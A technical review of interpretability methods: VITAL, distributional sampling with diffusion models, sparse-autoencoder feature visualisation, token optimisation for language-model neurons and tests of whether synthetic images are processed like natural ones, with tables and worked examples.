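VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, doesn't maximise the unit's activation at all. It looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images:

1. Collect reference images. For a class, these are random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, the program cuts training photographs into patches and keeps those that excite the unit most, with no more than one from each photograph.
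2. Run the references through the network and record each channel's activations at all positions in a few layers.
3. Sort each channel's activations from highest to lowest, and average the references rank by rank.
4. Do the same sorting for the synthetic image. Its highest activation in a channel should equal the average highest activation in the references, its second highest should equal the average second highest, and so on.
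5. Change the image by gradient steps to reduce the squared differences, along with small penalties on total variation and overall magnitude.

Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 0, 0, 8 and 4 on one reference image and 6, 0, 0 and 2 on another. Sorted from largest to smallest, these become 8, 4, 0, 0 and 6, 2, 0, 0, which average to 7, 3, 0, 0. If the synthetic image repeats the channel's motif at every position, with activations of 9, 7, 6 and 5, the squared differences from that average are 4, 16, 36 and 25. The largest corrections are therefore to the two weakest copies, which should not be there. A search that maximises the average activation would strengthen all four copies.

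Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so swapping two activations within a channel does not change the loss. The layout of the image therefore depends on deeper channels, which respond to whole arrangements of parts. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like competing methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

Reference photographs can also share irrelevant content. If a unit detects animals' ears and the animals usually stand on grass, plain matching will add grass to the image. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. It calculates relevance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the unit and assigns each earlier activation a share of the unit's response. In one of the paper's examples, a channel was highly active on the background behind an animal, but the background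 had almost no relevance to the ear unit.

The table shows three automatic tests on five ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy is the share of images that the network under study assigned to the intended class. FID measures the distance from a set of photographs. It differs so much between networks that its values are comparable only within one network. The zero-shot score is the share of images that CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, assigned to the right class name. DeepInversion is an older method that raises the class score and matches feature statistics.

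| Network | Method | Accuracy | FID (lower is better) | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt | MACO | 66.1% | 62.6 | 7.2% |
| | VITAL | 99.97% | 3.9 | 63.5% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9.2% | 1.80 | 9.3% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 0.20 | 10.0% |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 0.27 | 58.7% |
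| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 947.0 | 3.9% |
| | VITAL | 99.8% | 126.3 | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9% | 2318.9 | 17.5% |
| | VITAL | 89.6% | 147.3 | 56.0% |

CLIP's zero-shot score on real photographs was between 64.8% and 70.6%. It recognised VITAL's images almost as well, and for ViT-L-16 slightly better. The networks that produced DeepInversion's images classified every one correctly, but CLIP recognised only 10% to 30% of them, which shows why a separate network is a useful check.

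None of these tests shows whether VITAL's images are faithful to the unit. A method that copies the activations of zebra photographs should produce recognisable zebras even if the zebra unit depends on something else. Görgün and colleagues themselves note that FID is close to what VITAL optimises.

For classes, the basic version uses the labels to choose the references and matches layers before the final one. It doesn't use the class unit's own weights, so scrambling them wouldn't change the picture. The picture shows how the earlier layers represent photographs of zebras, not what raises the "zebra" score. For hidden units, the picture is more closely tied to the unit, because the method uses the unit's activation to select the patches and the relevance scores depend on the unit's inputs.

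The choice of references therefore partly determines what the image shows. VITAL is unlikely to reveal a preference for something the references don't contain. Polysemantic units cause a different problem. If half of a unit's patches show cats and half show cars, a whisker channel that peaks at 10 for cats and 0 for cars has an average peak of 5, which fits neither. Choosing references from a single cluster would avoid this, but the researcher would then be deciding in advance which facet to draw.

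Görgün and colleagues criticise generators because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which come from the generator. VITAL has the same problem with its reference photographs.

### Sampling around the peak

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a required average activation m:

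minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

Here p is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the activation of the unit or feature, and E_q is the average over images drawn from q. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare in p. The problem has exactly one solution:

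q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

The factor exp(βs(x)) makes images with high activation more likely. β controls how strong this effect is, and the required average m determines β. Z is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. When β is zero, q is the distribution of natural images.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image and β is 1:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share in p | p × exp(s) | Share in q |
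|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 0 | 90% | 0.900 | 29.5% |
| Weak feature | 2 | 9% | 0.665 | 21.8% |
| Strong feature | 5 | 1% | 1.484 | 48.7% |

The average activation rises from 0.23 to 2.87. Almost half the samples now show the strong feature, but the weaker kinds remain. Keeping only photographs above a threshold can reach the same average activation, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the result is never closer to p than q is.

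Ordinary activation maximisation with a penalty R finds the highest point of a similar distribution, exp(a(x) − λR(x)), in which the penalty takes the place of p. The highest point can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, if an image's colour values vary independently around mid-grey, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the single most likely image is plain grey, because grey is the most likely value everywhere, but nearly every sample is speckled. With d colour values, samples lie about √d from plain grey. The probability that a sample falls within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64), which is below one in a million for d = 100. An input to Inception V1 has about 150,000 values.

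The formula for q also covers the earlier work with generators. If s(x) is log p(y | x) and β is 1, then q is proportional to p(x) p(y | x), the distribution that Nguyen and colleagues tried to sample.

Zhou and colleagues draw samples with a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, their sampler, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image and calculates the feature's activation on it. It then shifts the noisy image in the direction that raises this activation. The samples only approximate q, because exact sampling would need corrections at every noise level, and these cannot generally be calculated. The sampler also stops shifting the image when the activation passes a set limit, and the formula for q has no such limit.

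### Results on DINOv3 and the detour through words

Zhou and colleagues tested the sampler on DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained without labels. They studied features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder and compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which Pennisi and colleagues introduced in 2025.

DiffExplainer uses a diffusion model that draws pictures from text. It adjusts the numbers that represent the words of the prompt until the pictures excite the chosen unit:

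c* = arg max E[s(x)], with x drawn from p(x | c)

Here c is the numerical form of the prompt. DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues, chooses actual words instead. Either way, the search can find only images that some prompt produces. This may matter little for a class such as "zebra", which has a name, but a hidden feature may respond to a curve or texture that no short description captures. Zhou and colleagues prove that any distribution that prompts can produce is further from natural images than q is, unless prompts can also produce q.

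The table gives averages for 100 randomly chosen features. Each method was tuned to reach roughly the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column gives the average score from four people who rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly four pictures shared a concept.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Rating by people |
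|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.0 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.8 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.9 |

All four people rated EnergyDPS highest, although for one of them its lead over MACO was only 0.13. The comparison with MACO is also uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues may have used a different method. They describe MACO as a search that adjusts pixels directly, whereas the original adjusts only the phases of the waves that make up the image. The ratings measure how clear a concept looks, and nobody tested whether it was the right concept for the feature.

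DiffExplainer activated the features nearly as strongly as the other methods did, even though it goes through words. However, its pictures often showed different subjects from both the top photographs and the other methods' pictures. In the one DEXTER example that Zhou and colleagues give, the activation was only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

For one feature, they also compared samples at different activation levels. At low activation, the samples showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. At high activation, they consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. An image of the maximum alone would have suggested a ball detector and would not have shown the feature's weaker response to courts.

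Even though these samples are as close as possible to natural images, they are still far from them when the activation is high. For another feature, the group used a score called KID to measure the distance between guided and unguided samples from the same diffusion model. The distance was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and 64.7 at 16.2, about the level used in the main comparison. Two sets of unguided samples differed by only 0.32.

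### Hidden preferences and invented ones

A realistic image may not reveal a neuron's preference for something strange. If one kind of image is a billion times rarer than another, the two appear equally often in samples from q only if the rarer kind has an activation higher by ln(10⁹)/β, or about 20.7/β. A smaller preference will seldom appear in the samples. A larger β makes it easier to see, but only if the generator or diffusion model can produce the rarer kind of image. Zhou and colleagues accept that their method may miss evidence that affects the model's output but looks unnatural.

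The usual reason for keeping the image close to real photographs is that an unrealistic image may suggest a preference the unit doesn't have. A checkerboard can come from the way a network shrinks its input, and interference can combine faint features that never appear together in a photograph. If a pattern never occurs in photographs, leaving it out gives a better account of what excites the unit in ordinary use. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that some patterns people can't see occur in photographs and help with classification, so a method that removes everything strange would remove those too.

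Realistic images can be just as misleading, because the added knowledge fills in whatever the unit's activation does not determine. Zhou and colleagues showed this by guiding their sampler with a second score, which measured how well the picture matched a description of a great white shark. As they increased the weight of this score, the subject of the pictures changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. When they guided the sampler towards a reference image instead, the samples came to resemble that image, again at roughly the same activation. Very different pictures can therefore activate the feature strongly, so the feature cannot be responsible for everything in any one of them.

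The group also replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, keeping the features the same. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while NRQM barely changed. These scores indicate some loss of quality but don't identify which objects in the pictures changed. Comparing pictures of the same feature from several diffusion models trained on different photographs would be a more direct test. Content that appeared with all of them would be more likely to come from the feature, although models trained on similar photographs could all add the same content themselves.

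A realistic image can still reveal a strange preference through what is missing from it. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using a generator to find images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches and trees with no birds. The generator had been trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird, so a lack of training examples probably doesn't explain their absence. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the captioning network still described a bird.

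## Sparse features and language models

Another way to make the images clearer is to change what the search maximises. If an image is incoherent because its unit responds to several unrelated things, a unit that responds to only one thing should give a coherent image. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide such units.

### From units to sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from a few features chosen out of many. If h is the list of activations in the layer, the encoder computes the features z, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation of h:

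z = σ(W(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

W and D are matrices, and b and c are constants. The function σ usually sets negative or weak results to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than units. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the features, so the autoencoder learns to keep most of them at or near zero.

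To maximise feature i, the computer runs an image through the network as far as the chosen layer and then through the encoder. The decoder plays no part. If σ only replaces negative results with zero, the gradient for an active feature is

∂zᵢ/∂x = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ∂hⱼ/∂x

Each step of the search is a weighted combination of the steps for the individual units. When the feature's activation is zero, its gradient is also zero, so the search must start from an image that already activates the feature.

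Negative weights can remove unwanted meanings from a feature. Suppose one unit gives 1 for a cat and 1 for a car, while a second unit gives 1 for a car only. A feature with weights of 1 and −1 on these units gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a car. A search for images that maximise the first unit may mix cats with cars, but adding a car to an image does not raise the feature's activation.

Other causes of incoherence remain. Features in earlier layers still add up, and averaging over positions still favours repetition. The encoder was also trained on ordinary inputs, so a search may find images on which it no longer separates the meanings.

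### Diffusion models

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the image and then decodes the result into pixels. They compared single channels of one layer with features from an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on that layer. Their procedure has four stages:

1. At each of the model's 1,000 time steps, count how often the feature is among the 20 most active across the training images. Choose up to three peaks in this count.
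2. Generate a starting image by adding the feature's direction to the layer while the model runs, which is called steering.
3. Adjust the compressed image by gradient ascent for 100 steps, separately for each peak.
4. Decode the result into a picture.

The model expects a certain amount of noise at each time step, so the search can mix fresh noise into the compressed image z before every forward pass:

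z_noisy = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ, which depends on the time step, sets how much of the image remains. This helped with some features and hurt with others, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran both versions and kept the better picture.

The table gives three of their main examples:

| Target | Optimised images | Highest activation | Ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | 14.3 | 3–5 |
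| Channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one time step, noise at two others | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Autoencoder feature 9984 | Strokes from top left to bottom right | 10.6 | 3–4 at most |

The dataset images that most activated feature 9984 shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the diagonal is hard to notice without the optimised picture. The steered images had no consistent diagonal, so the strokes probably didn't come from the starting image. A direct test would be to mirror the dataset images, reversing the diagonal, and see whether the activation falls.

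Feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three peaks, and its dataset examples also contain people. The activation reached 6.7 at time step 621, 3.4 at step 381 and 1.8 at step 121, where the pictures were plain and resembled the starting image. Of the three peaks, the feature was active least often at step 621, although that peak produced a clear figure and the highest activation. How often a feature is active is therefore a different quantity from how strongly an image can activate it.

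Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that the channels' pictures are muddled because the search found adversarial peaks. But feature 9984 also reached about three times its ordinary maximum, so a coherent picture can push activation just as far outside the normal range as an incoherent one.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the channels as a controlled comparison, in which any difference in clarity must come from the autoencoder, but the two searches used different settings. The chann

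 search penalised total variation and smoothed the gradients. The autoencoder search did neither, but it had a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the compressed image near their usual values, and its steering was ten times as strong on the scale used. They chose these settings by eye. They had a reason to treat the two differently, since even a light total-variation penalty washed out most of the autoencoder images. But this means that any difference in clarity could come from cleaner features, better-suited constraints, or both.

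The constraints also affected what the pictures showed. The picture for feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd until stronger random transformations turned it into cables, which also appeared in the feature's dataset examples. Every channel and feature tested without a steered starting image gave only noise, so constraints are evidently still needed when the target is cleaner.

### Image classifiers

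In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) adapted ResNet-18 to ten ImageNet classes, then trained an autoencoder on the network's last 512 activations. The search for an image that maximises one of the autoencoder's features penalises large pixel values and total variation, and randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image started as noise, then developed circles, and ended up with objects that had the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

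This single example doesn't show that the autoencoder helped. The class score for "golf ball" is also a weighted sum of the same 512 activations, so maximising that score directly might give a similar picture. Flovik's encoder has no σ, so its features can be negative. If a strongly negative value of a feature marks a class, maximising the feature shows the opposite of what marks the class.

Flovik has better evidence of what the features do in the network. When Flovik weakened the final weights in proportion to how much the "church" feature contributed to each activation, accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. A "tower" feature was active for both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it mainly lowered accuracy on petrol pumps. Neither a picture of a tower nor the photographs that activated the feature most would have shown that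 difference.

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a network that distinguishes healthy human neurons from neurons with mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. Ordinary channels often responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two kinds of structure inside cells. The optimised images for autoencoder features resembled recognisable arrangements, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. Park and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye.

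### How clean the features are

All these studies assume that autoencoder features have clear meanings. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with dataset images instead of optimised ones. They split each image into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe each one. A language model read the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and proposed a concept. Using only that concept and new captions, it then predicted the activations for five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

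Researchers tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. Average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the models' activity. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

Low scores don't prove that the features are unclear, because captions leave out visual detail and the language model can make mistakes. The captions do carry useful information, since shuffling them lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01 in one combination. In a survey of 16 people, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 across 14 images, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues didn't score the vision models' original units in the same way, so the results don't show whether the autoencoders improved on them.

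None of these four studies measures whether images of autoencoder features are more coherent than images of neurons under the same constraints. The earlier experiment on DINOv3 doesn't either, since it compared ways of making images for the same features. A fair test would make images for randomly chosen neurons and features from one layer, using the same range of settings, and have people rate them without knowing which images came from neurons and which from features.

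### Searching over text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient ascent can change an embedding slightly, but the result generally matches no token, as there is no word a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat". Replacing the changed embedding with that of the nearest token can lose most of the activation. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) recounts that Bäuerle and Wexler ran into this problem in 2018 with BERT, an early language model from Google. Poerner, Roth and Schütze had moderate success the same year with smaller models, using a continuous approximation to the choice of tokens.

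Later methods use the gradient only to suggest replacements. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding of the current token u, the predicted effect of replacing u with v is

Δa ≈ g · (e_v − e_u)

where e_u and e_v are the embeddings of the two tokens. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But swapping a token is too large a change for the estimate to be reliable, so the program has to check the suggestions by running the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to attack language models, works as follows:

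1. Start with a random sequence of tokens.
2. Compute the gradient and list the most promising replacements at each position.
3. Create a batch of new sequences, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the list.
4. Run the model on all of them, keep the best and return to step 2.

This search usually ends in gibberish. To get more natural text, Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty:

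t* = arg max [a(t) − λC(t)]

C(t) is the cross-entropy of the text t, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability a language model gives each token given the tokens before it. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, average 3.7, or a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token. Because the best λ differs between neurons, the algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), improves eight texts at once, each with a different λ.

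The results show the same trade-off as images do. For one neuron in the second layer of Pythia-12B, an open language model, nearly grammatical text about "discoursing agencies" produced an activation of 2.59. The highest activation, 6.71, came from a string that included "Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent".

Token searches also get stuck easily. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may make the text worse, even though replacing both would improve it. In 60 runs on one neuron from different random starts, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a low result may reflect a failed search rather than a neuron that responds weakly. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) addresses this by growing several separate groups of texts from single tokens before replacing any tokens. It grows them by adding likely tokens and keeping the most activating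 texts. On autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this method consistently outperformed EPO and Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

### Optimised text against dataset text

The neuron in those 60 runs, neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Thompson and colleagues compared texts optimised to activate it with the 64 most activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, the optimised texts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than the passages did.

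Some of these texts combine phrases that writers normally use separately, such as "ie for example". Each phrase adds to the activation, so the texts resemble the mixtures in optimised images. The search also showed that the neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", which would be rare in a dataset. Above an activation of 5, the neuron responded almost exclusively to phrases about examples, but lower activations had many other causes, so its strongest inputs make it look more specialised than it is.

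Optimised text raised the activation of another neuron, number 1000 in layer 3, above the dataset maximum of 4.6. Even its strongest inputs had no clear common subject. They included list numbers, the word "depending" and words for components, such as "modules".

The advantage of optimised text over dataset text also depends on how unnatural the optimised text is allowed to be. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. EPO reached higher activations when it could use any text. When they kept only optimised text with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper end of the normal range, the dataset did slightly better.

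Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, made the comparison for 205 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. They added two versions of EPO. EPO-Assist regularly asks GPT-4o, a larger language model, for variations on the current texts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the most activating tokens and has another model rewrite most of the rest. The table shows how often each method exceeded the highest activation among the features' top dataset examples, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9:

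| Method | Features on which it beat dataset text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 68.8% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% |

GPT-4o was given each feature's top dataset examples and an automatic description, but had no access to activations while writing. Its low score suggests that the descriptions often miss what activates a feature most. For one feature, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but optimised text reached higher activations by naming famous people from the past. Another had a misleading description and responded mostly to the number "1".

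However, the upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is loose, since it allows a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,000. The limit of 6 in the Pythia experiment corresponds to about 1 in 400, though for a different model. The win rates therefore don't show that the features respond more strongly to natural text than the dataset examples suggest. The two new versions of EPO also raise the same question as image generators, because a second model supplies some of the words to make the text more fluent.

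### When natural examples mislead

Dataset text can be misleading too, because a neuron can seem to have a clear meaning in one dataset and a different one in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers its last layer uses to summarise each sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

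To find out how common this is, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two people looked at every set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did, so a consistent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

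Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ between them. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the ten most extreme often share a subject even if the direction does not represent that subject. Third, people see patterns that may not be there, and some annotators found them far more readily than others. A few unusual sentences do not fully explain the illusion. It remained after the researchers removed the most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences, which had accounted for 48% of top activations in that collection.

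The same problem could affect tests of autoencoder features. Chiaburu's group used images from the same dataset to propose a concept and to check it, so a concept could pass the test but fail on other images. Optimised inputs don't depend on one dataset in this way, but a search may find only one of several activation peaks.

Some of BERT's neurons kept part of their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by activation and counted common words in each group. Within a single collection, roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed the word's frequency rising or falling steadily with the neuron's activation. The frequency rose in all four collections for only 0.8% of pairs, and fell in all four for another 0.8%. Chance would almost never produce such agreement, so these pairs are evidence of stable meanings. Finding them required sentences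 from the whole range of activations, because the ten sentences that activate a neuron most may share a more noticeable subject unrelated to the neuron.

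## Whether synthetic and natural images are processed alike

A synthetic image can be clear and excite its unit strongly even if the network processes it quite differently from photographs. People can build networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks behave on photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues designed the most direct test of whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

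Photographs of the same class tend to show the same parts, such as a cat's paws or an aeroplane's wings. If some units in the middle of a network respond to paws and others to wings, two photographs of cats should activate some of the same units. A synthetic image made to maximise the "cat" unit's activation should activate those units too, if the network processes it as it does a photograph. If the image reaches a high "cat" score through other units, it reveals little about how the network recognises a real cat.

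### Comparing activity layer by layer

The group made images for class units in the last layer of Inception V1, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose the last layer because training assigns each of its units to one class, so nobody has to guess what a unit detects. Their search ran for 512 steps by default, compared with 2,560 in the original method.

They then ran pairs of images through the network and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations in each layer. This measure ranks all the activations in the layer from lowest to highest, separately for each image, and compares the ranks. It is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. There were three kinds of pair:

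- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class

Inception V1 has 138 layers, counting every intermediate step, and the largest has 802,816 activations. The group estimated that comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years. They therefore picked 10 classes at random, made 10 synthetic images for each, and correlated a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs the network misclassified.

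### A scale from 0 to 1

Raw correlations are hard to compare between layers. *Feature Accentuation*, which repeated the measurement, reports that they vary greatly between neighbouring layers of different types. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's result:

score = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, r_different is the average correlation between photographs of different classes, and r_synthetic is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class. The score is 1 if synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if synthetic images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

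In a hypothetical layer, photographs of the same class correlate at 0.30, photographs of different classes at 0.20, and photographs and synthetic images at 0.21. The score is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1. It is low even though the raw correlations of 0.21 and 0.30 are fairly close, because most of the 0.30 is similarity that any two photographs share.

The scale also magnifies errors where the class makes little difference to a layer's activity. In the invented layer, an error of 0.01 in r_synthetic changes the score by 0.1. If r_same were only 0.22, the same error would change the score by 0.5. The group excluded the few layers where the gap between the two baselines was below 0.01 and averaged the curve over seven neighbouring layers to reduce noise.

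### Near zero for two thirds of the network

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the network's activity for a photograph of a cat was about as similar to its activity for a synthetic cat as to its activity for a flower or a pizza. The score rose in the last third, though the point where the rise begins is approximate because of the smoothing.

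The choice of measure doesn't explain the result. In an appendix, the group reaches the same conclusion with raw correlations as with rescaled ones, and also with Pearson correlation, which compares the activations themselves instead of their ranks, and with cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is much faster to calculate, so the group used it to compare every pair from the ten classes, which also rules out the possibility that the result came from the particular pairs sampled.

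Geirhos and colleagues concluded that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The higher scores in the last third do not change this conclusion, because a later layer can respond in the same way to different activity in earlier layers. Suppose a late unit adds the activations of two earlier units. A photograph that gives them activations of 1 and 0 and a synthetic image that gives them 0 and 1 both produce a sum of 1, so the late unit responds identically to the two images even though they activated different earlier units.

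Some similarity between the last layers' responses to synthetic and natural images is built into the test. The search changes the image until the "cat" unit responds strongly, and the layers just before that unit have to produce that response. Their activity will therefore tend to resemble what natural cat images normally produce there, however the earlier layers processed the image.

### Unusual images

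A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images had low similarity scores only because they were unlike the photographs used in training. Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard networks, whose accuracy drops by about 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activity than a photograph and a synthetic image had, except in the last few layers. The group inferred that an ordinary shift away from the training data could not explain the low scores, though they acknowledged that synthetic images might be a far more extreme case.

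This check is weaker than it looks because both photographs in each pair came from the new collection. It shows that unfamiliar photographs of one class resemble each other inside the network, but not that an unfamiliar image resembles a familiar one. Comparing drawings of cats with ordinary photographs of cats would be closer to the reviewer's question. But even if unfamiliarity explained the low scores, the network would still process synthetic images differently from natural ones. The explanation would matter mainly for deciding how to improve the synthetic images.

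### Reasons the scores may be too low

A more serious problem is that the test compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels with 112 by 112 positions each, and the correlation treats each activation as a separate unit. Suppose an eye-detecting channel has four positions, with activations of 5, 0, 0, 0 for one image and 0, 0, 0, 5 for another. Both images contain one equally clear eye, but because the eyes are in different places, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations is −0.33.

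Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, so the baseline of 1 already allows for some layout differences. However, photographs tend to share conventions, such as an object near the centre and sky at the top, while an optimised image can have eyes and fur anywhere. Later layers also have fewer positions, and none remain by the class scores, which may explain part of the rise at the end. Averaging each channel over its positions before calculating the correlation would show how much of the difference is due to layout.

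The test also lacks a fourth kind of pair, a photograph and a synthetic image of different classes. Synthetic images have unusual colours and textures, which could lower their correlation with every photograph. In the invented layer, suppose synthetic cats have a correlation of 0.20 with photographs of cats and 0.10 with photographs of aeroplanes. The score would be 0, even though matching the class raises the correlation as much for synthetic images as it does for photographs. The synthetic images would be unusual overall but still contain the right evidence for their class.

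A third objection comes from the main argument for optimised images, which is that they separate the causes of a unit's response from what merely accompanies them. An optimised image of a cat without the sofa or the lawn should not activate the units that respond to sofas and lawns. Photographs of cats do activate those units, and the test counts this as a difference.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and the same 220 are the most active in every cat photograph, in no particular order. Suppose also that only 20 of those 220 affect the "cat" score, and that photographs of different classes have unrelated activity. If a synthetic image activates those 20 units most strongly and all the others at random, its similarity to cat photographs would score only 20/220, or about 0.09, even though it activates all the units that affect the "cat" score.

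Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from photographs in low-level features. They argue that the middle layers should still match, because Olah's group describes units there as responding to parts of objects, and a useful image of a cat should contain a cat's parts. This argument is partly convincing. If 110 of the 220 shared units affected the score, the same calculation would give 0.5, so leaving out the background can explain a score near 0 only if most of what photographs of cats share has little to do with recognising cats. But the right parts in the wrong places would still lower the correlation. A good control would be to cut cats out of photographs and place them on a plain background. If the cut-outs scored well, a missing background could not be the reason that synthetic images score badly.

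### Correlation and the path to the unit

The group defines a path as a set of connected units that begins at the input and ends at the unit under study. But their correlation covers every unit in a layer, including active units that don't affect the "cat" score.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a paper on methods that identify the parts of an image responsible for a decision, notes that similar activations show that two states of a network are close, but only an intervention can show that the output depends on particular units. To test this for the synthetic cat, one could find the units that raise the "cat" score on photographs, switch them off, and check whether the synthetic image's score falls too. If it did, its score would depend on the same units even though the activity of the whole layer looked different.

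*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces paths more directly, in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Its method extracts a circuit for each class, meaning a set of connections that together carry out the computation, and measures how far two circuits overlap:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for "revolver". The revolver circuit was most like those for rifles. Comparing the circuits for photographs and synthetic images in the same way would better test whether the network processes them alike. Repeated runs for one class recovered a common core of connections but not identical circuits, so this comparison would need its own baseline.

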